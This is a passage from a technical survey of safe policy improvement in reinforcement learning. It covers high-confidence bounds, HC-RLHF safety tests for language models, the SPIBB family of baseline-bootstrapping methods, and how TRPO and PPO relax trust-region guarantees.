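The table shows how the margin depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities.

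| Largest ratio at each step | Largest weight after 20 steps | Margin with 10,000 trajectories | Trajectories needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 4,200 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 0.08 | 27,000 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 0.47 | 880,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 | 41 | 6.6 billion |

With this bound and a realistic amount of data, the candidate has to keep its action probabilities within about 10% of the old policy's, much like the limit on the importance weight in Deep SPI. Longer tasks tighten the limit because the ratios at each step multiply. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.05 per step can produce a weight of 131.

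Some methods therefore restrict the candidate from the start. In one version of high-confidence policy improvement, the candidate must be a mixture of the old policy and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration. If each has a weight of one half, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. Thomas and colleagues added this limit to prevent overfitting, which here means choosing a candidate that looks good only on the training set. They chose the mixing weight by cross-validation on the training set. On mountain car with the concentration inequality, this reduced the data needed for an improvement from 900 trajectories to 400. The restriction is optional in this method and helps most when data are scarce.

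*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) combines a fixed limit with a test to train a controller for language-model agents. The controller decides which agent to call next and which earlier outputs that agent may read. Every candidate controller must keep its ratios between 1 − η and 1 + η, where η is a step size from a short list. The current controller then collects fresh trajectories, and the method accepts the best candidate only if a lower bound on its gain is positive. Round k is allowed a failure probability of δ/2ᵏ, so the total stays below δ. The controller therefore improves monotonically with high probability, but it can never start using a choice to which its predecessor gave zero probability.

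The test allows Liu and Xiong to look for gains that the usual surrogate objective misses. For example, calling an extra agent early on may help only if a later agent reads its output. Neither change helps alone, so an estimate that only adds up the effects of separate changes misses the gain. Their method, IAPO, also estimates the effects of pairs of changes. On three small test problems, it achieved the best possible gain every time and accepted no harmful update, while the usual objective failed on two.

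### Tighter bounds

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, which almost never occurs. The old cart, for example, drives slowly 20 times in a row in only about one in a million trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds on a 20-step version of mountain car. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

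| Inequality | Effect of extreme values | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Margin grows with the largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Uses the measured variance; largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Depends on the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | Depends on a chosen cap | 0.154 |

The capped version is their own. It replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. If m is the average of the capped values and v their variance, the bound is

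m − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

A low cap leaves some of the policy's real performance out of the estimate, but a high cap makes the last term of the bound large. In this example the best cap was about 100. To keep the bound valid, the method chooses the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculates the bound from the rest.

For the cart with a ratio of 1.5, suppose every return is 1, so the candidate's true performance is also 1. With 10,000 trajectories and a cap of 50, the bound is typically about 0.69, which is 0.31 below the true performance instead of 41 below it.

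Capping the weights still leaves it hard to test a policy far from the one that collected the data, because the variance of the weights also grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the cart example, the average squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Over 100 steps it would be about 5 billion, and a cap low enough to control the variance would remove nearly all of the candidate's performance from the estimate.

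Confirming a small improvement also takes a lot of data. In an advertising simulator built from a large company's data, the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one earned 0.086. The capped bound needed 2 million trajectories to show an improvement with 95% confidence, and then guaranteed only 0.077. With 5 million, it guaranteed 0.0803. The company's website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data, but few robots could.

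Newer bounds don't need a cap. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) derives one from a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average weighted reward is higher than some value x. If the true average is x, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, we can reject x as too low. The smallest value not rejected is the 95% lower bound. The paper's guarantee depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards and requires no tuning. The paper applies it to single-step problems, but the betting argument works for any nonnegative values.

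The learner can also avoid multiplying ratios over whole trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that using the Markov structure of a problem can reduce the dependence on its length from exponential to polynomial. The learner then has to estimate other quantities, such as how often the candidate would visit each state.

*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) tested such alternatives on mountain car, using three methods that learn from recorded data. One imitates the policy that produced the data, one keeps the new policy close to it, and one has no such limit. The last two produced better policies, but a bootstrap test based on importance weights never detected the improvement. Tests that used a learned model of the environment, alone or together with importance weights, did detect it, in one case by the fourth batch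 of 300 trajectories. However, a learned model weakens the guarantee, because a bootstrap measures the error from limited data but not from a model of the wrong form. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped".

### Why only one candidate takes the test

If a method tests many policies on the same data and returns one that passes, the chances of error add up, as they do over many updates. The chance of accepting a bad policy can be as high as δ times the number of candidates. High-confidence policy improvement avoids this multiple comparisons problem by choosing one candidate before using the test set.

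A method can also test m candidates if it gives each one δ/m. Thomas and colleagues do this for the short list of insulin policies, and Liu and Xiong for their list of step sizes. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to √ln(m/δ), so at δ = 5% the margin for a million candidates is only about 2.4 times as wide as for one. Getting back to the original margin takes 5.6 times as much data. These figures assume that the largest possible weighted return is the same for all candidates, but in practice the candidates furthest from the old policy have much larger weights.

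Most policy classes are infinite because their parameters can take any value in a range, so δ/m is zero. One solution is a covering argument, which places a grid over the class, fine enough that every policy is close to a grid point. It applies the union bound to the grid points, whose number is called the covering number, and adds a small allowance for the distance from a policy to the nearest one.

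For a neural network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 grid values for each, the covering number is 1,000^10,000. Its logarithm is about 69,000, so the margin is about 152 times as wide as for one candidate, and narrowing it to the same width takes 23,000 times as much data. A covering argument also requires similar parameters to produce similar performance estimates, so the policy class must again satisfy a smoothness condition.

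### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound deals with an infinite class in another way. The learner chooses a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, and draws its policy from that. The margin depends on how far the posterior is from a prior, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

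average performance ≥ average estimate − √( R²(1−γ^(2H)) / (N(1−γ²)) · τ · ( KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ) ) )

Both averages are over policies drawn from ρ, and μ is the prior. N is the number of trajectories, H is their length, and R is an upper limit on the weighted reward. The mixing time τ is the number of steps until the distribution of states hardly depends on where the trajectory started. Because the bound holds for every posterior at once, the learner can use all its data both to choose a posterior and to certify it.

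This freedom comes with restrictions much like those in earlier sections. Suppose the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, centred on the parameters θ₀ and θ. Then

KL(ρ‖μ) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ²)

The penalty grows with the distance from the prior and shrinks as the parameters become more random. A single fixed choice of parameters has an infinite KL divergence from such a prior, so the bound gives no guarantee for it. For example, with R = 1, γ = 0.99, τ = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 long trajectories, the margin is 0.41 on returns of up to 100 if the posterior equals the prior. If each of a network's 10,000 weights moves by one σ, the divergence is 5,000 and the margin rises to about 16.

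Coverage still matters because the limit R applies to rewards after importance weighting. Zitouni and colleagues cut off large weights to stay within this limit. As with the capped bound, this keeps the guarantee valid but underestimates the performance of policies that differ greatly from the one that collected the data.

Their algorithm, PB-SAC, adds the bound to a standard learning method called SAC. Every 20,000 steps, it adjusts the posterior to raise the lower bound. On four simulated movement tasks, PB-SAC performed about as well as plain SAC, and the lower bounds rose during training and stayed informative. However, the bounds depend on an estimate of the mixing time, and if that estimate is too low, they are higher than is justified.

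PB-SAC certifies a level of performance but does not reject updates that lower performance. It retrains its value estimates each time it adjusts the posterior. When Zitouni and colleagues removed this step for comparison, the estimates no longer matched the policy after each adjustment, so performance fell sharply and then gradually recovered.

PAC-Bayes bounds also cover common policy classes in single-step problems. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) applies them to softmax and Gaussian policies by treating each as a random mixture of deterministic policies, so that the randomness in the policy's actions serves as the posterior.

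### High-confidence RLHF

The coverage problem disappears if the test data comes from running the candidate policy. Running an untested policy on a warehouse cart is the risk the test is supposed to prevent, but a language model can answer test prompts without any user seeing the answers.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this to apply the Seldonian framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Here the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. Their method, HC-RLHF, learns two scores from human comparisons: a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It then works as follows:

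1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train the language model to earn a high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit.
3. Let the trained model respond to the prompts in the safety set, and score the responses with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
5. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

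The candidate generates the responses, so they need no importance weights. Training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, because optimizing a learned reward too far can make responses worse. But the safety guarantee does not depend on this penalty. It would hold even for a deterministic model, or for one that has nothing in common with the original. The guarantee applies to the learned cost, which may or may not measure real harm.

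The upper bound comes from a t-test:

upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of responses and t a constant that depends on δ and m. This is exact only if the average cost follows a normal distribution, which the proof assumes. With thousands of independent responses this is usually a good approximation, but it makes the method quasi-Seldonian.

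Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this assumption if the costs had known limits, and Chittepu and colleagues also describe that version. Suppose costs lie between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 responses and δ = 10%, the t-test adds about 0.10 to the average cost and Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.68. Without importance weights, the margin from the rigorous bound is small enough to use, and more responses can shrink it.

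The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate by training the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 10%. All 30 trained models passed the test, and all were safe on a large separate dataset, as measured by the cost model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. But the resampled datasets overlap, so the trials weren't independent. And because every candidate passed, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

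Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar cost limit but no test. It used Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 safety prompts and five cost limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single training run. HC-RLHF's deliberately pessimistic training may explain the difference as much as the test does, since the test can reject a model but can't make it safer.

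The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common after release, or that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. Fresh responses cover the model's behavior on the prompts in the safety set, but not on prompts the set lacks.

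## Why do some methods copy the old policy wherever data are thin?

A test on held-out data accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. If the policy includes a sure improvement in one part of the warehouse and a risky change in another, the test may reject both changes. The methods in this section also learn from a fixed set of records, but they decide action by action, and change the old policy only where records are plentiful. Their guarantees mostly rely on counting how often each action occurs in each state, so they apply to problems with finitely many states and actions.

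### Comparing two policies in every plausible model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate a model of the environment from the records and then work out how wrong it could be. The estimated probability of each next state is its share of the recorded outcomes. If an action has N records in a state, the absolute errors in these probabilities add up to at most

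e = √( (2/N) · ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) )

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every state and action at once. In a problem with 25 states and four actions, at δ = 5%, it takes about 5,000 records of an action to bring e down to 0.1. With 12 records or fewer, e is above 2, the largest error possible, so the data rule out nothing.

Every model within these limits is plausible. The method looks for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline, across all plausible models m, is as large as possible:

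max over π of min over m of [ J_m(π) − J_m(π_b) ]

The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the policy chosen to maximize the smallest gain across the plausible models has a smallest gain of at least zero. If the true model is among the plausible ones, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

Both policies need to be compared under the same model, because otherwise a test can reject a policy that is certain to be better. Suppose both policies pass through a state that leads to either +10 or −10, nobody knows which, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way. The new policy is better by 1 in either case. A cruder test that compared its worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, would reject it, and would also reject the baseline when compared with itself.

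The best policy may have to be random. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, two models are plausible and the agent has two alternatives to the baseline:

| Policy | Performance in model 1 | Performance in model 2 | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first alternative | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between them | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

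The coin toss guarantees a gain of 0.5 here, although no deterministic policy guarantees any gain. The randomness hedges between the possible models, so it wouldn't help if the agent knew which model was true.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. If only the new policy's performance mattered, one could find its worst model by picking the plausible outcomes with the lowest values in each state. But a bad outcome may hurt the baseline too. Whether it widens or narrows the gap between the two policies depends on how often each one reaches that state, which depends on the outcomes in other states. Petrik and colleagues prove the problem is hard by showing that it can encode any puzzle that asks which statements must be true for a whole formula to hold.

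The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transitions are known exactly, because its performance is then the same in every model. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this. It did best in most cases on a battery-trading problem, where the physics of the battery was known and only the movement of prices was uncertain. The assumption is plausible for a deterministic baseline that collected a lot of data. But if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the assumption implies that the whole model is correct, so the algorithm no longer guards against errors in the model.

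### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the problem tractable by restricting the policies instead. Their method, SPIBB, needs the baseline's action probabilities, the records and a count threshold N∧:

1. Count the records of each action in each state.
2. Mark every action with fewer than N∧ records in a state as uncertain there.
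3. Estimate a model from the records.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability it has under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values for the new policy in the estimated model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the warehouse cart comes to a junction where the baseline goes left with probability 0.5, straight on with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.2. Most records of right turns are missing from the log, so it contains 100 records of going left, 40 of going straight on and 3 of going right. The count threshold is 20.

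| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 40 | 3 |
| Estimated value | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Greedy policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The greedy policy would always turn right, based on only three right turns that happened to go well. SPIBB keeps the probability of turning right at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to going straight on, the better of the two well-recorded actions.

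The performance difference identity explains why copying helps. Written with action values instead of advantages, it says that the gain from a new policy depends, in each state, on the sum of

(new probability − baseline probability) × value of the action under the baseline

At the junction this is −0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0 × 9 = 0.5. The right turn's value is multiplied by zero, so it makes no difference whether its true value is 9 or −100. Only errors in the values of well-recorded actions can mislead the learner. SPIBB repeats its update in an estimated model, so its proof also has to allow for errors in that model.

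The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) + G − 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

V_max limits the size of any value, and G is the gain that the estimated model predicts. G is never negative because the baseline is in the restricted class. The policy may still be worse than the baseline, but by no more than the last term. For a given V_max, that term grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), whereas importance weights can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

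### The threshold in theory and in practice

To keep the possible loss below some amount ζ, whatever the predicted gain turns out to be, the threshold must be

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ )

The table compares this with the thresholds used on three small test problems, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%. Two of the problems are from Laroche and colleagues. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) uses the third, Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over.

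| Problem | States | Actions | Accepted loss ζ | Threshold required | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 0.1 | 33 million | 5 or 20 |
| Random problems | 50 | 4 | 0.1 | 56 million | 10 |
| Wet Chicken | 25 | 5 | 8 | 2.1 million | 7 |

(Scholl and colleagues give 1.83 million for Wet Chicken, but that figure fits δ = 95%, not the 5% they state.)

These are records of each action in each state, not of the whole problem, and the accepted losses are large. On the gridworld, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so a loss of 0.1 is half of the possible gain. On Wet Chicken, a loss of 8 would reduce a baseline of 29.5 to 21.5, barely above the 20.7 of a random policy. With the threshold of 7 that people use in practice, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,300, which is vacuous on a task where returns lie between 0 and 80.

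SPIBB nevertheless works well with these small thresholds. Laroche and colleagues repeated each gridworld experiment on 100,000 random datasets and measured both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning, which relies on the estimated model everywhere, improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learner treated a few lucky outcomes as typical. With a threshold of 5, SPIBB was safe except for slight losses on the smallest datasets. With a threshold of 20, it was safe throughout and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

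A method that maximised worst-case performance without comparing it to the baseline's did far worse. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. On the random problems, a poor baseline was easy to beat, and ordinary learning did better than SPIBB when data were scarce. With a near-optimal baseline, only SPIBB and its relaxed variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

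The relaxed variant lets the policy take uncertain actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often. If the right turn at the junction had an estimated value of 4, this variant would drop it and always go straight. The variant has no guarantee, because three records are weak evidence for dropping an action, just as they are for adopting it. Yet in most experiments it was better and safer than the original. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes is probably bad. When they collected the data with a random policy instead, the variant lost its advantage.

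They also trained a neural network this way to steer a simulated helicopter. No state recurs exactly in that task, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. Standard deep learning from the same data did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with a threshold as low as 1, and in the worst 10% of runs once the threshold reached 8. The theorem does not cover these approximate counts.

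### Soft-SPIBB and the gap in its proof

A hard threshold treats 19 records as worthless and 20 as sufficient. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for each state:

Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s,a) shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so changing the probability of a familiar action counts less towards the limit that Soft-SPIBB sets. Suppose e is 1/√N. At the junction, each unit of probability moved from left to straight on counts 0.26 towards the limit, and each unit moved from left to right counts 0.68. A limit of 0.1 would allow a shift of 0.39 towards going straight on or 0.15 towards turning right. With the estimated values in the table, the shift towards turning right still gives the larger estimated improvement, so Soft-SPIBB would raise the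 probability of turning right from 0.2 to about 0.35, which SPIBB would not allow.

Nadjahi and colleagues presented the method as provably safe. Their proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a path. After any action, the average error at the next step must be less than 1/γ times the current error. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose an action leads to one of four states with equal probability, and the data contain 100 records of that action. Each of the four states then has about 25 records. Having a quarter as many records doubles the error, but with γ = 0.9 the assumption allows it to grow by a factor of only 1.11.

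With n equally likely next states, the error grows by a factor of at least √n, so two next states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the random problems from the original experiments and found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for γ above 0.6. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think Soft-SPIBB is safe, though it may still be safe in practice.

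Their repair builds on another theorem in the original paper, which covers policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state. The original algorithms met this condition only if they stopped after one round. The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, enforces it in every round. It judges the baseline's action values by averaging recorded returns instead of calculating them from the estimated model, because the statistical bound in the proof applies to averages of independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then satisfies, from every starting state,

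performance ≥ baseline performance − ε · G_max/(1−γ)

where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The proof again uses the performance difference identity. It splits each action value into an estimate and an error. The estimates favour the new policy in every state because the algorithm requires it, and the budget limits the contribution of the errors to εG_max per step.

The returns must be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Scholl and colleagues' main test of the guarantee used one long trajectory of Wet Chicken, in which returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

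They set ε to 0.01 in that test, which permits a loss of 8. The table shows the average performance in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The baseline scores 29.5 and the best policy 43.1.

| Steps of data | Error from Hoeffding's inequality | Error from the empirical Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

Performance didn't fall below the guaranteed 21.5 in any run, so the bound is probably much too loose. Even with a million steps in a problem with 25 states, the algorithm achieved less than half of the possible improvement. When Scholl and colleagues tuned it for performance instead, the best settings were ε = 1 and δ = 1, which guarantee nothing, because the limit of 800 on the loss then holds with a probability of at least zero.

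The same experiments compared methods that restrict the policy with methods that leave it unrestricted but subtract a penalty from the value of uncertain actions. The penalty methods usually had better average results, especially with plenty of data. When data were scarce, the restricted methods did better in the worst 1% of runs, which matter most for safe improvement.

### Getting by with fewer records

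Most of the required threshold comes from the term 2^S, which makes the threshold grow in proportion to the number of states. The term is included because an action might lead to any combination of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Each question has only two possible answers, so it needs far fewer records than estimating all the probabilities together. Only the proof uses this conversion, and the learner never has to carry it out. The logarithm in the threshold becomes ln(8S²A²/δ).

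For a problem with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 10% and an accepted loss of 0.1, the thresholds are:

| States | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

This requires almost no extra assumptions, and it is worse than the original only in problems with few states and many actions. A second version has a still lower threshold, but it assumes that every value of each yes-or-no probability is equally likely before any data are seen. For 100 states it still requires more than 10 million records of each action in each state, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. In their experiments, they therefore chose a small threshold by hand, calculated the loss it permits, and used the lower threshold that permits the same loss under the new bound. On the gridworld, the second version began to improve on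 the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB.

Using knowledge about the environment reduces the data needed by much more. Suppose a warehouse cart is equally likely to skid anywhere on a slippery floor. If 20 locations have 10 records each, a learner given this fact can combine them into 200 records of skidding. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools counts in this way. With a threshold of 200, its method needed less than a hundredth of the data that SPIBB needed on the gridworld and on a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent.

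They also remove some actions before looking at any data. An optimal policy never takes an action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by taking another action. Removing such actions can reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100, but only two of the five test problems, Taxi and Pac-Man, had any.

Pooling requires knowing which probabilities are equal and which transitions are possible. It also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the problems, some of the worst runs fell below the baseline, and pooling made these drops more severe. On rock-paper-scissors, a threshold of 1,000 suppressed the problem while keeping the savings. All the drops were within the permitted losses, but those limits were large, at about 41 for rock-paper-scissors with the lower threshold and 2,895 for Taxi.

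Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change the policy in fewer places. Their method recommends an action in a state only if the action has enough records there and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average in that state. States with such an action are called decision points. In all other states, the method leaves the decision to whoever or whatever made it before. The resulting bound depends on the number of records required, but not on the number of states and actions.

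The decision-point method can find improvements that a more pessimistic method misses. Suppose an action appears often in the data and leads to many different states, all good but each rarely visited. A method that penalises every rarely visited state would avoid the action, even though the action's average return is well established. On a gridworld, the decision-point method matched the average performance of its competitors and also improved safely in the worst runs.

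SPIBB requires the baseline's probabilities, while the decision-point method doesn't need them during training. Sharma and colleagues are thinking of medicine, where nobody can write down a doctor's policy as a formula, but the doctor can review a short list of suggested changes. The doctor must remain available to make all the other decisions.

All these methods assume that the baseline is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that removes actions too likely to lead to a state marked as unsafe. They use the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, then find the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state if every probability takes the least favourable value in its range. The shield forbids an action if this chance is below a threshold, and SPIBB chooses among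 the remaining actions.

The ranges are wide when data are thin. If each range has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it extends 0.44 on either side of the estimate with 20 records, and 0.06 with 1,000. On four test problems, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance in most cases, particularly with small datasets. Using the shield requires knowing which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. Each action is assessed only by what may happen from that point on, so the shield does not limit the risk that builds up over a whole run.

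### How the restriction loosens

SPIBB measures every change from a fixed baseline, so it restricts the whole set of allowed policies as well as each update. With no records, that set contains only the baseline, and it grows as data accumulate. Once an action has enough records to pass the threshold, the learner can change its probability, provided another action in that state has also passed. Deep SPI's limit on importance weights, unlike SPIBB's restriction, does not depend on the number of records.

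How fast the class grows depends on how often the baseline tries each action. A deterministic baseline provides records of only one action per state, so the class never grows. Scholl and colleagues wrote a deterministic policy for Wet Chicken but had to make it act at random 10% of the time to get usable data. Each of its less favoured actions then has a probability of 2%, so passing a threshold of 7 takes about 350 visits to a state, and passing the threshold that the theorem requires would take about 100 million. In one of Wienhöft and colleagues' test problems, the baseline takes each inferior action with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so collecting 20 records of such an action would take about two million visits.

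If the learner can deploy its new policy and collect more data, the strict version of SPIBB has an advantage over the relaxed one because it keeps taking uncertain actions as often as the baseline did. The counts for those actions continue to rise, so the learner can eventually tell whether they are good. The relaxed version may drop an action after three bad trials and never try it again.

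## Do the guarantees survive in practical algorithms and language models?

PPO and its variants, the usual choice for training language models, derive from the trust-region theorem by way of TRPO. The theorem's penalty allows only tiny steps, so TRPO and PPO both drop some of its conditions. Unlike the methods in the last two sections, PPO and its variants do not test a finished policy or count records.

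### What TRPO changes

Each TRPO update looks for the policy with the highest estimated gain among those whose average KL divergence from the old policy stays within a fixed limit. Schulman and colleagues list three differences between this procedure and their theorem.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) sets the radius of the allowed region by hand, at 0.01 in every experiment, instead of calculating a penalty. TRPO then maximises the estimated gain alone, which usually takes the new policy to the edge of the region. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the theorem's penalty at that edge is 39,600 × 0.01 = 396, while no policy within the radius can have an estimated gain above about 14. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that a step to the edge improves the policy. It could do so only if the radius were below about 0.000013.

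They also limit the average divergence, whereas the theorem requires a limit in every state. Suppose the old policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and always takes the same action there. If the new policy takes that action with probability 0.00005, the KL divergence in that state is about 10, but this adds only about 0.01 to the average. If the new policy also visits that state more often, it can perform much worse than the old one.

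Finally, TRPO uses estimated advantages without the allowance for estimation error that Kakade and Langford included. Schulman and colleagues say the same arguments would apply to TRPO, but omit them for simplicity.

The maximum divergence was practical to calculate only on cart-pole. Learning there was somewhat slower when the maximum was limited instead of the average, but the effect was otherwise similar. TRPO also learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in simulation, and Schulman and colleagues report that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". But their learning curves for these tasks are averages over five runs, and an average can rise while individual runs fall.

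### What PPO changes further

PPO, which Schulman and others introduced in 2017, has no constraint at all. It changes the objective instead. For each sampled action, it uses

min( r · A, clip(r) · A )

where r is the action's importance weight, A is its estimated advantage, and clip(r) is the value closest to r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the objective stops rewarding an increase of more than 20% in the probability of a good action, or a decrease of more than 20% in that of a bad one.

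Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy outside the clipping range, but it doesn't prevent the policy from moving there. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large it is. If that step overshoots the range for an action, the gradient for that action becomes zero and nothing moves the policy back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that a policy can move arbitrarily far outside the range.

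*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difference between PPO and TRPO by constructing a clipping rule that gives exactly the same update as a sample-based version of TRPO. This rule limits the total change across all the actions sampled in a state, so a large change to one leaves less room for the others. PPO limits each action's change separately.

| The theorem needs | TRPO uses | PPO uses |
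|---|---|---|
| A limit on the distance in every state | The average over sampled states | The ratio for each sampled action |
| A penalty calculated from the discount factor and the advantages | A fixed radius of 0.01 | A fixed clipping range, often 0.2 |
| Exact advantages | Estimates, with no allowance for error | Estimates, with no allowance for error |
| A new policy that respects the limit | A search along the step for such a policy | No check |

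### Do the algorithms keep to their own limits?

Doubts about the link between theory and practice go back to *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). With the small number of samples typically used, the true reward looked jagged as a function of the policy's parameters, and the surrogate objective was not always an accurate guide to it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that TRPO's maximum KL divergence was several orders of magnitude above the limit it enforces on the average, so an algorithm can satisfy its own limit while far exceeding the theorem's.

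For PPO, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) concluded that the trust region depends heavily on how one optimises the clipped objective, rather than on the objective itself. Experiments in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) support this. With clipping removed and a small learning rate, the average KL divergence stayed within bounds on all eight simulated control tasks.

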